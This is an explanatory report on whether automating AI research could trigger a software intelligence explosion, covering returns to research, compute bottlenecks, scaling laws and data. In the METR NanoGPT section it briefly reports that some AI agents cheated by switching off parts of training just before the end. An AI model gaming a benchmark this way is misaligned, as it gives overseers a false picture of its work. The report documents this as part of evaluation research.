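In this model, AI never takes over every task. An explosion only requires the human share of tasks to shrink fast enough, say from 10% to 1% to 0.1%, while the AI workforce grows. The theory is therefore easier to test before full automation, because researchers can measure how quickly AI is taking over tasks now.

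### Estimating capability returns

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks with a record of which ones AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 categories, weighted each by staff time, and rated how far AI has automated it, but it published only the totals. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, here the length of task a model completes half the time. He assumes a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer.

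He then needs to know how research hours divide between short and long tasks. From 96 tasks that METR timed with skilled people, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work still left to people. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more training compute, which he leaves out because an explosion driven by software has to manage without it. The capability returns are then

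$$\frac{1.31 \times 0.46 \times 1.93}{(1-0.61)\times 0.86} \approx 3.5$$

The 60% above follows from 1.31, which describes the spread of task lengths. In natural logarithms, the time horizon grows by 1.93 a year and research staff by 0.86. Tadepalli reports 3.45 (interval 0.60 to 8.22) and estimates efficiency at 1.07 (interval 0.45 to 2.52).

The capability returns still meet the condition after either of two pessimistic changes, but not after both. If he fits the spread of task lengths to all tasks longer than one hour, rather than four hours, 1.31 becomes 0.52 and the capability returns fall to about 1.4. Setting *σ* to zero has nearly the same effect. Making both changes lowers the returns to about 0.5. The median in his simulations is 2.01, well below 3.45, because the ranges he draws from include many less favourable values.

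The estimate for projects that last weeks is also an extrapolation, because only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours and the longest took 18.5 hours. Unlike much research, METR's tasks have a clear scope and can be scored automatically. Length may also be a poor guide to difficulty. A researcher might decide in ten minutes to abandon a line of work, but AI might still be bad at such decisions even when it can program for a month without help.

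In 37% of Tadepalli's simulations, capability returns exceeded 1 but efficiency returns did not. The reverse happened in 7%, and neither exceeded 1 in another 7%. The remaining 49% produced an explosion, though he does not treat that share as a probability. He is more confident that efficiency is usually the tighter constraint, as it was in 80% of the simulations.

He suggests that a government trying to prevent an explosion should therefore slow efficiency gains first. At his baseline, a 6% cut in efficiency returns would be enough. But across his interval the necessary cut ranges from zero to about 60%, so the baseline figure is little use as a target. The model also omits the need for compute to run experiments, which could slow research even if both conditions held.

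### What one more point of capability must add

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much more research a lab gets done when its models become slightly more capable, and whether that is enough to make the next improvement arrive sooner. This approach doesn't require a list of tasks. They measure capability with Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model.

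Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that the product of three elasticities exceeds 1:

$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first is the return to research. They set it to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have each roughly tripled every year. The second, *ε*<sub>*R,C*</sub>, is the proportional gain in research effort from one more ECI point. The third, *ε*<sub>*C,A*</sub>, is how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency. They estimate it at 6.5 from the relation between models' training compute and their ECI scores, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points.

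They have almost no direct evidence on the second elasticity, so they work out how large it would have to be:

$$\varepsilon_{R,C} > \frac{1}{1 \times 6.5} \approx 0.15$$

Each additional ECI point must therefore raise research effort by at least about 15%. At that rate, the 4.5 points from a doubling of efficiency would nearly double research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

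For comparison, they take the fourfold gain in output that Anthropic staff reported from using the company's models. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any gain at all. If those 16 points produced the whole fourfold gain, each added

$$4^{1/16} - 1 \approx 0.09$$

or 9%. To meet the 15% threshold, the gain over the same 16 points would have had to be more than ninefold.

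The fourfold figure is a weak input. Staff gave it for Claude Mythos Preview, a different model from the one in the 16-point comparison. It also describes their own output. Research needs chips as well as people, so total research effort probably rose by less. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over 16 points, those gains would be only about 2% to 4% per point.

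The threshold is no more certain. Cunningham and colleagues take their figure for efficiency growth from a 2024 study of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. They also cite an estimate by Ho that efficiency across all stages grows tenfold a year. With that estimate and the same growth in inputs, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, so a 9% gain per point would already exceed it. But their figure for input growth barely accounts for the compute that labs now spend on running AI coders. Counting that compute would lower the return to research and raise the threshold.

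Their paper also gives a way to estimate the missing elasticity from labs' spending. Older data on the trade-off between training and running models imply that one ECI point is worth about 15% to 30% more AI researchers. The gain in total research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of the research budget that goes to running AI researchers. A 15% gain would require that share to be between half and all of the budget. Labs don't publish the share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still well below the share for staff or experiments. This supports their conclusion that AI progress has not yet become self-sustaining, although the calculation relies on a 2023 estimate of the trade-off.

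The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the latest points may have added more than the earliest ones. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### Picking the low apples

A lab might also get a large benefit from AI once and then little more. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent, a system that carries out a task on its own, to a robot that picks apples faster than a person but can't reach the top of the tree. If *q* is the share of possible improvements within the agent's reach, the share still on the tree is

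$$q\,e^{-hx_H-ax_A} + (1-q)\,e^{-hx_H}$$

where *x*<sub>*H*</sub> and *x*<sub>*A*</sub> are spending on people and on agents, and *h* and *a* are the rates at which each finds improvements. Spending on agents appears only in the first term, so no amount of it can reduce the second.

Suppose an algorithm has 100 possible improvements and an agent can reach 30 of them. One agent run finds 80% of those 30, or 24. A person with the same budget finds 24% of all 100, also 24. A second agent run then finds only about 5 more, while a second round of human work finds about 18 more. So one agent can do as well as one person while two agents do much worse than two people.

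The cheapest strategy is to use agents until their returns fall to match those of humans, then switch back to humans. Each new generation of models can take the work further, which brings another jump in progress. Cunningham and Shetty expect overall progress to be smoother than this, because companies release models often and human discoveries give agents new things to improve.

Jumps of this kind could still become self-sustaining if the improvements each generation finds raise the next generation's reach by more than its own reach had risen. Whether they do depends on how many improvements lie just above the current reach, which nobody knows. The model also leaves out the help that agents give to human researchers and the limits on compute for experiments.

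Agents have improved algorithms that experts had already worked on. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better programs, made an important part of the training code for its Gemini models 23% faster. Many of the other improvements by AI are shallower. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, human contributors invented a training method called Muon that cut the time by 21%, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it. Two of the AI contributions, replacing slow code with standard library calls and merging two chip operations, improved the time by about 1% each.

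### Growth spurts and narrow gains

AI may also speed up some parts of model development much more than others. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one. If AI makes that step ten times as efficient, training as a whole becomes 1.8 times as efficient. If it makes the step a hundred times as efficient, the overall gain is still just under twofold. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. A spurt can also end because an algorithm nears its own limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

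They expect the largest boosts in work whose results take little compute to check, such as making finished models run faster. A new model design is harder to judge, because a lab may need a very large training run to find out whether it works. A few months of rapid progress could therefore come from the easiest parts of the work and end when those run out.

AI could also get rapidly better at research on algorithms without improving as fast at other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The feedback loop requires only the narrow ones. For example, suppose the elasticities of the feedback loops sum to 1.2, so algorithmic progress accelerates. If each 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency also weakens its effect on broad capabilities by 0.3%, the relevant sum for broad capabilities is only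 0.9, and their growth does not accelerate.

In that case, mathematics and software might advance very quickly while work that is hard to score or has little data changed slowly. The gap might not last. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a system built to do well on benchmarks could discover algorithms that learn from far less data, which would help with almost everything. Even a narrow acceleration could matter a great deal for safety if AI quickly got better at finding flaws in software.

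### Evidence from inside AI companies

Anthropic, which sells AI, has published the most detailed figures on how much AI contributes to AI research. According to its *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the true gain in productivity is almost certainly smaller, because counting lines ignores their quality. The fourfold gain that Cunningham and colleagues use is the median answer in Anthropic's March 2026 poll of 130 research staff.

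Claude's strongest results are on tasks where someone else has set the goal. Anthropic regularly gives its models code that trains a small AI model and asks them to make it run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

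In another test, Claude agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best, compared with 23% for two human researchers who worked for about a week. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Their method also did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

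Anthropic found less evidence of good research judgment. It asked its models what to do next at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the person's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, and another Claude model judged the answers, the test is better evidence of improvement between models than of how they compare with people. Anthropic says that large gaps remain in choosing goals.

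Still, the company argues that AI would bring "compounding acceleration" even if it never learned to choose good research directions, since people could concentrate on the few percent of work that requires this. Tadepalli's model suggests that the acceleration would not keep compounding if people permanently kept some of the tasks. If they kept 5%, research effort could reach at most 20 times the human level when *σ* is zero, or about 2,200 times when it is 0.61. Either would be an enormous one-time gain, but once the lab neared that limit, progress would slow as discoveries got harder, unless the human share kept shrinking.

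According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. The increase suggests that the company finds AI coders much more useful than before, but it doesn't show how much faster OpenAI's research is going.

Self-reports can't answer that question either. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced software developers worked on 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. AI made them slower. Models have improved greatly since then, but nobody has published a similar trial inside a leading AI company.

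### Testing agents on their own

METR (2026) compared AI agents with human workers using an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which both achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The budget can cover labour, the cost of running the agent and compute for experiments, which ordinary benchmarks often leave out.

METR tested the method on the NanoGPT speedrun. Contributors had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. Two of the most active contributors said that cutting it by a further 1% took roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then let AI agents continue from the 78th record, with a budget of up to about $10,000 each.

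According to The Decoder's article *METR introduces a new metric*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. Their expenditure horizons were at most $3,300. METR estimates that people would have gained about 4% for $10,000. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, were random noise. Some agents also cheated, for instance by switching off parts of the training just before the end. An agent's contribution was tiny compared with the total human work on the speedrun, which The Decoder values at about $250,000.

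These results look very different from Anthropic's 52-fold speedup, but the apple-picking model can explain much of the gap. Anthropic's test starts from code with plenty of easy improvements left, whereas METR's starts after people have found most of them. Earlier AI systems had also helped with the speedrun, so some of the improvements easiest for agents to find were probably gone. The two tests also used different AI models.

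METR's comparison may be somewhat unfair to agents. Its human figure covers only labour, while experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs. METR thinks more economical experiments would not change the horizons dramatically, because the agents' progress levelled off early. The human figure is also very uncertain, as it comes mainly from two interviews and an AI model's estimates of the work.

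Newer models might also do better than those METR tested, which did not include Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* ranks 18 models on a related contest after 153 runs without human help, and Fable 5 and Opus 5 are both well ahead of Opus 4.8. The ranking can't show whether people would have achieved the same results for less money, but it suggests that METR's figures may already understate what agents can do.

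Neither contest tests people and AI working together, which is how most AI research now happens. METR expects a good researcher with an agent to outperform either one alone, though its 2025 trial shows that this isn't guaranteed. To measure the benefit, METR would have to compare the same researchers with and without AI, which it says would be hard to organise.

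## Compute for experiments and training runs

Even AI systems that could do all of a lab's research would need chips to test their ideas and train the next model. If the lab's stock of chips were fixed, a shortage of compute for experiments would slow the discovery of better algorithms, and a shortage for training would limit how much the lab could gain from the algorithms it already had.

Experiments use more compute than final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and they cite similar shares for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models. The 90% covers all training that did not directly contribute to a released model, so it may include very large runs as well as quick tests. Companies have not published the split between large runs and small tests, which matters because a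 lab can increase the number of small tests much more easily than the number of large runs.

### More researchers on the same chips

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a formula in which the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, is constant. For AI research it reads

$$R = \left(\alpha L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\alpha)E^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

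where *R* is research effort, *L* is labour from people or AI, *E* is compute for experiments and *α* is the weight on labour. Here *σ* describes how easily labour replaces experiments, whereas in Tadepalli's model it described how easily work on one task replaces work on another. At *σ* = 1 the formula becomes *L*<sup>*α*</sup>*E*<sup>1−*α*</sup>, the version in Davidson and Houlden's simulation.

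Suppose the two inputs have equal weight, and a lab's labour grows a thousandfold while its compute stays fixed. If *σ* is 0.5, both exponents inside the brackets are −1, and research effort becomes

$$\left(0.5\times 1000^{-1}+0.5\times 1^{-1}\right)^{-1}\approx 2$$

times what it was. Other values of *σ* give very different results.

| *σ* | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
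|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | no change |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 4.5 times | 5 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | about 30 times |
| 1 | 32 times | none |
| 2 | 266 times | none |

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson reports that economists' estimates for other industries correspond to a *σ* between about 0.45 and 0.87. If AI research were similar, unlimited labour could make it only 2 to 100 times as fast. Writers at Epoch AI had used a value of 0.7, from a study of US manufacturing, to argue that a software-only acceleration would die out before efficiency rose tenfold.

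The threshold for acceleration also depends on *σ*. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out the conditions for a lab with fixed chips and fully automated research. If *σ* is above 1, the usual threshold of *r* > 1 applies. If *σ* is exactly 1, *r* must exceed 1/*α*, because only labour grows. If *σ* is below 1, no value of *r* can sustain acceleration as long as discoveries keep getting harder.

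Even at *σ* = 1, *r* depends heavily on labour's weight. Ho and Whitfill estimate from labs' spending that this weight is only about one third, whereas Davidson and Houlden assumed one half. Using one third would cut Davidson and Houlden's median *r* on fixed chips from 1.2 to 0.8, and it puts all of Ho and Whitfill's own central estimates below 1.

### Evidence from labs' spending

Nobody has published a trial that varied a lab's labour and compute separately. Whitfill and Wu instead study how AI companies responded as chips became cheaper relative to staff. A company that wants the most research for its money will buy more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper, and it will shift further if compute is a good replacement for people. With *w* for wages and *p* for the price of compute, the relation is

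$$\ln\frac{E}{L} = \sigma\ln\frac{w}{p}+\text{constant}$$

so *σ* is the slope of a line through the data.

They assembled 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took staff numbers from a business database, wages from financial statements and job postings, compute prices from chip rental rates, and training compute from Epoch AI's estimates. They had no yearly figures for experimental compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024.

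The slope was 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of experiments a lab could run near the size of its largest models, to allow for the possibility that labs need larger experiments as their models grow. The estimate fell to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that adding researchers is useless without also running more of these large experiments.

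Both results come from the same history. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and labs bought far more of it per employee, as we would expect if compute can replace labour. But training runs grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Labs still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as we would expect if they cannot do without such experiments.

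Neither estimate is reliable. The first drops to 1.49 on data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold. With equal weights, though, the ceiling at 0.89 would still be high, at about 300 times.

The missing data on experiments weaken the second estimate more. A ratio of one third is hard to reconcile with the 90% share, which implies nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs. If the true ratio were constant, using the wrong value would not affect the estimate, because it would only move the line up or down. But a constant ratio also implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so the data contain no variation in one of the two inputs. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly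 wrong.

Ho and Whitfill think little more can be learned from data like these. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many improvements they find, and testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials. Most researchers won't be able to afford some tests, since checking an improvement at frontier scale takes as much compute as a frontier training run.

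Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper options. A lab could give random amounts of compute to AI agents instead of human teams. It could also ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Getting more from the same chips

Davidson's most important reply to the compute objection is that better algorithms can reduce the compute that experiments need. If they halve the compute needed to train a model of a given capability, a lab can run twice as many experiments on such models and twice as many AI researchers. In the formula, *L* and *E* then both rise in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort whatever the value of *σ*, so the ceiling disappears and the threshold returns to *r* > 1.

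Better algorithms don't let a lab run more useful experiments if those experiments have to be close in size to its best model. They improve the experiment and the best model equally, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Davidson answers in the Forethought note that the world can run far fewer of these experiments than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI chips. Algorithms still kept improving. That is good evidence that progress does not strictly depend on near-frontier experiments, but it doesn't show that labour alone could replace them, since total compute for smaller experiments was also growing.

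Labs could also learn more from small tests. If a test at a thousandth of full size accurately predicted the full-size result, a lab could run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To change them, AI researchers would have to predict full-size results from ever smaller tests.

The improvements that matter most may be the hardest to test in this way. In *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities?*, Henry Josephson reports that his team at the University of Chicago's XLab found that the algorithmic improvements that add most to capabilities at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Josephson considers this a crux in the debate over a software intelligence explosion.

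Better researchers would waste fewer experiments because they could have better ideas, design more informative tests and stop a run once its outcome was clear. Estimates from manufacturing leave out these gains because they measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey by Lifland and Kokotajlo in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. That would be a large gain without extra chips, but no lab has ever had such a workforce.

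The Forethought note also questions whether estimates from other industries apply. These estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would raise it by several orders of magnitude. Substitution also tends to be easier over longer periods, possibly because firms adapt their ways of working to the inputs they have, and fast-thinking AI systems might adapt in days or weeks. Davidson finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and thinks *σ* most likely lies between 0.83 and 1.

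In the comments on the LessWrong copy, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, he accepted another argument for values in this range, that the ratio of labour to compute in AI research has already changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard bottleneck. Another commenter objects that the ratio would change unless the two were perfect complements, so the change is weak evidence about *σ* without a comparison with prices.

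Outcomes can still differ greatly across the range from 0.83 to 1. In the table above, a thousandfold rise in cognitive labour gives three times as much research effort at the top of Davidson's range as at the bottom, even though he says that compute would make little difference until labour had grown about 100,000-fold.

Acceleration is even more sensitive. With Davidson and Houlden's median values, better algorithms speed up research only while a 1% increase in labour adds more than about 0.42% to research effort (*β*/*λ*, or 0.25/0.6). If *σ* is 0.83 and the inputs start with equal weight, labour's contribution falls below this threshold once labour has grown about fivefold. Research would still be much faster than today, but it would be slowing down unless experiments came to need less compute, so Davidson's case depends heavily on that happening.

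He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10% to 40%, where "explosion" means that effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold in under a year with no extra hardware. He calls these numbers very tentative, and they reflect his judgment of all the arguments together.

Experiments also take time, however many researchers a lab has. Ho and Whitfill note that the Jones equation sets no limit on how much work can happen in parallel, so it implies that enough researchers could make unlimited progress almost at once. In practice, researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

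In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient algorithms could make experiments and training runs progressively shorter. After efficiency doubles, a lab could repeat a three-month run in six weeks. If it used the efficiency gain to train a more capable model instead, the run would still take three months. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, making labs shorten their runs as progress sped up barely changed the results.

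### Returns to training compute

Developers track a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. As training compute *T* grows, loss falls roughly according to a scaling law:

$$\text{loss} = m + kT^{-b}$$

Here *k* and *b* are constants, and *m* is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text is never fully predictable. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured *b* at 0.093 in small models. They also cite a value of 0.154 from the 2022 Chinchilla study, which used different data.

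With a scaling exponent of 0.093, each doubling of compute removes about 6% of the loss above the minimum. If a model's loss starts 1.5 above the minimum, a thousandfold increase in compute lowers it by about 0.71, and another thousandfold increase lowers it by only 0.37.

Benchmark indices have not flattened in the same way. According to Cunningham and colleagues, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, across many orders of magnitude. Their slope of 6.5 means that scores rise about 15 points for every tenfold increase in compute.

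The two patterns are compatible. Each doubling removes the same percentage of the remaining avoidable loss, so an index rises steadily if it gains a fixed number of points each time the avoidable loss falls by that percentage. Tasks with many steps may behave like this, because a small fall in errors has a large effect on them. A model that makes a fatal mistake in 2% of steps completes a 34-step task about half the time. If the rate falls to 1%, it can complete a task of about 69 steps equally often.

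Returns to compute still diminish, since each gain of 15 points takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Progress has looked steady because training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At 15 points per tenfold increase, that growth alone would add 9 to 10 points a year, and this yearly gain would end if labs stopped adding compute.

### Algorithms that work best at large scale

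Effective compute treats a better algorithm as a multiplier on compute that is the same for small and large models. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption. They tried to find out which improvements were responsible for the 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency that an earlier study had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

Researchers took a small modern model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements individually gave less than a twofold gain in compute efficiency. Together, all the tested improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying their separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Adding published estimates for better data and other untested changes brought the total to about 76-fold, or roughly 1.5-fold a year.

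Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing progress when they compared designs at several sizes. Transformers, the design behind current language models, largely replaced an older one called the LSTM after 2017. A transformer needed about an eighth of the compute that an LSTM did to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a better level. At the compute of 2023 models, they estimate that the switch reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

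Another gain came from dividing compute better between model size and training data. An influential rule from 2020 recommended too little data for large models, which the Chinchilla study later corrected. Following the old rule made little difference for small models, but at 2023 scale it required 3.7 times as much compute. Improvements that work equally well at every size multiplied the gain by another 2.6, bringing the total to about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total gain.

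The large-scale figures are extrapolations from models with at most 29 million adjustable numbers, so small errors in the measured slopes could produce large errors in the result. However, the two changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in slopes by 25% either way. The LSTMs might also have done better with better tuning. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate, and better data or many small improvements might explain the gap.

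If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each piece of text, need about half the compute of ordinary transformers at any size. If a lab trained a larger mixture-of-experts model every year without changing the algorithm, the models' efficiency would appear to grow by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary transformer.

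Estimates of *r* that use such rates may therefore count some of the growth in compute as progress in algorithms. This also weakens Davidson's argument about near-frontier experiments, because some of the progress that continued while those experiments became scarcer may have come from larger training runs.

### If training compute stops growing

Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme model to show what scale-dependent progress could mean for a software intelligence explosion. In the conventional model, capability *C* is algorithmic efficiency times training compute, or *A* × *T*. They replace it with

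$$C = \min(A,T)\times T$$

In this version, better algorithms raise capability only while *A* is smaller than *T*. Suppose a lab has 100 units of training compute and algorithms at level 25, so its capability is 2,500. If AI researchers raise the algorithms to level 100, capability rises to 10,000. If they go on to level 1,000, capability stays at 10,000, whereas the conventional model would give 100,000. The lab then needs more training compute to raise capability further. Doubling it to 200 would quadruple capability to 40,000, because the algorithms are already above level 200.

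A software-only acceleration would therefore stop when *A* reached *T*. The elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency would fall from 1 to 0, so the product of the three elasticities in the condition for self-sustaining acceleration would be zero however productive the AI researchers were. Real algorithms are unlikely to hit such a sharp limit, but a gradual decline in this elasticity could also push the product below 1.

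Cunningham and colleagues also offer a different explanation for the bias towards large scale, based on what economists call directed technical change. Labs may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because their runs were steadily growing. They had little reason to look for algorithms that make better use of a fixed budget, and could not have tested algorithms that need far more compute than they had. Under a lasting limit on compute, human or AI researchers might look for different improvements and keep finding them.

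Some evidence supports this explanation. The compute needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold in seven years, even though GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. Contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, which uses a small model, cut the model's training time more than twentyfold. But large labs had little reason to optimise such small models, so there were probably many easy gains left. Frontier labs have already put enormous effort into their largest models, and nobody has shown that labs could keep improving those models at a similar rate on fixed compute.

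A lab in that position might also overlook good algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some improvements may look modest in small runs, or even make results worse, and show their full benefit only in larger ones. They conclude that regulation or limited supplies of energy or chips could slow the discovery of algorithms as well as their use.

### Time horizons under slower compute growth

Compute could also keep growing at a slower pace. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how that would affect METR's time horizon. In their model, the horizon depends on effective training compute, and algorithms improve only through experiments. If compute for training and experiments grows at the same steady rate *g*, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows at *r* times that rate. The growth rate of the time horizon is then

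$$e\,(1+r)\,g$$

where *e* is the percentage gain in the horizon from 1% more effective training compute. If *e* and *r* stay the same, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

Using OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028, the model predicts that AI will complete one-month tasks at a 50% success rate in 2033, instead of 2029 if the past trend continued. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

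The length of the delay is more informative than the particular years, which depend on spending plans from 2025 and on a time horizon that doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At the faster doubling rate since 2023 that Tadepalli uses, AI would be able to do one-month tasks sooner in both cases.

To test part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family uses nearly the same algorithms throughout, so differences in compute should explain most of the differences in performance. Time horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both families. With adjustments for family and benchmark, a single slope explained 91% of the variation. Gains levelled off somewhat in the largest models, possibly because of how developers divided compute between model size and data. Adjusting for this division raised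 the share of variation explained to 95%, but some signs of levelling off remained.

The comparison gives some support for a constant *e*, but it can't show whether experimental compute drives algorithmic progress, because the number of people working on OpenAI's algorithms grew exponentially along with its compute and time horizons. Suppose training compute and algorithms each contribute half of the growth in the time horizon. If algorithmic progress depends entirely on experimental compute, halving compute growth also halves growth in the time horizon. The reduction is only a quarter if algorithmic progress depends entirely on labour and labour keeps growing at its old rate.

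Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their main model rules out a software-only explosion, because labour never limits progress in it. METR's researchers, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), also expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, but thought that more investment in algorithms would make up for part of the loss. They considered it likely that AI would automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours, which would let AI complete one-month tasks sooner. The forecast of a seven-year delay leaves out that effect, so it assumes that extra AI researchers can't make up for missing chips.

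## Data, money and chips

AI progress partly drives growth in compute, because better models bring in revenue and investment, much of which companies spend on chips. It can also increase the supply of data. A capable model can write training examples for its successor, and people who use it at work leave records of how they do their jobs. These feedback loops are slower than AI improving its own algorithms, because they depend on customers, factories and power plants. But they could keep progress going where a software-only acceleration would run short of compute.

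### Kinds of training data

Developers first train a language model on text that people wrote for other purposes, mostly web pages. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a scaling law that separates the effect of this text from the effect of the model's size:

$$\text{loss} = m + \frac{u}{N^{p}} + \frac{v}{D^{q}}$$

*N* is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, *D* is the amount of text, and the other letters are constants. A lab that runs out of text can keep enlarging its model, but the last term stops shrinking. Adding text also has diminishing returns. If *q* were 0.3, each doubling of *D* would shrink the last term by about 19%.

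Labs also use other kinds of data, which differ in how soon their returns diminish and in whether AI can supply more.

| Kind of data | Where returns diminish | Can AI produce more? |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | Labs have already used most of the public web | No |
| Filtered text | Each round of filtering leaves less to gain from the same stock | AI can design and test better filters, but can't enlarge the stock |
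| Synthetic text, written by AI | Unclear, and probably sooner if nobody checks the text for errors | Yes, for the price of running a model |
| Reinforcement-learning environments, where a model practises tasks and receives a score | A task teaches little once the model always succeeds | Partly, since AI can write tasks and scoring code |
| Records from deployment | Common situations fill up first, and rare ones accumulate slowly | Yes, but only as fast as the work itself happens |

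Environments and expert-written examples cost a lot of money. In 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge estimated that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI labs. The environments he describes include close copies of websites such as Amazon and Airbnb. He guesses that spending on data has grown about as fast as spending on compute, from a much lower base, but says he lacks the figures to confirm this. Cunningham and colleagues also found almost no public estimates.

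### How much progress came from better data

When added compute does not explain an improvement, forecasters often count it as algorithmic progress. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that much of this improvement comes from better data. He compares Llama 2 with Qwen3, a later model with almost the same design that performs far better. Llama 2's training data was mostly random web pages, whereas Qwen3's also included vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge bases his argument on his experience in the field and offers no detailed evidence. His explanation also implies that some of the gain comes from training on data that developers chose to resemble the benchmarks.

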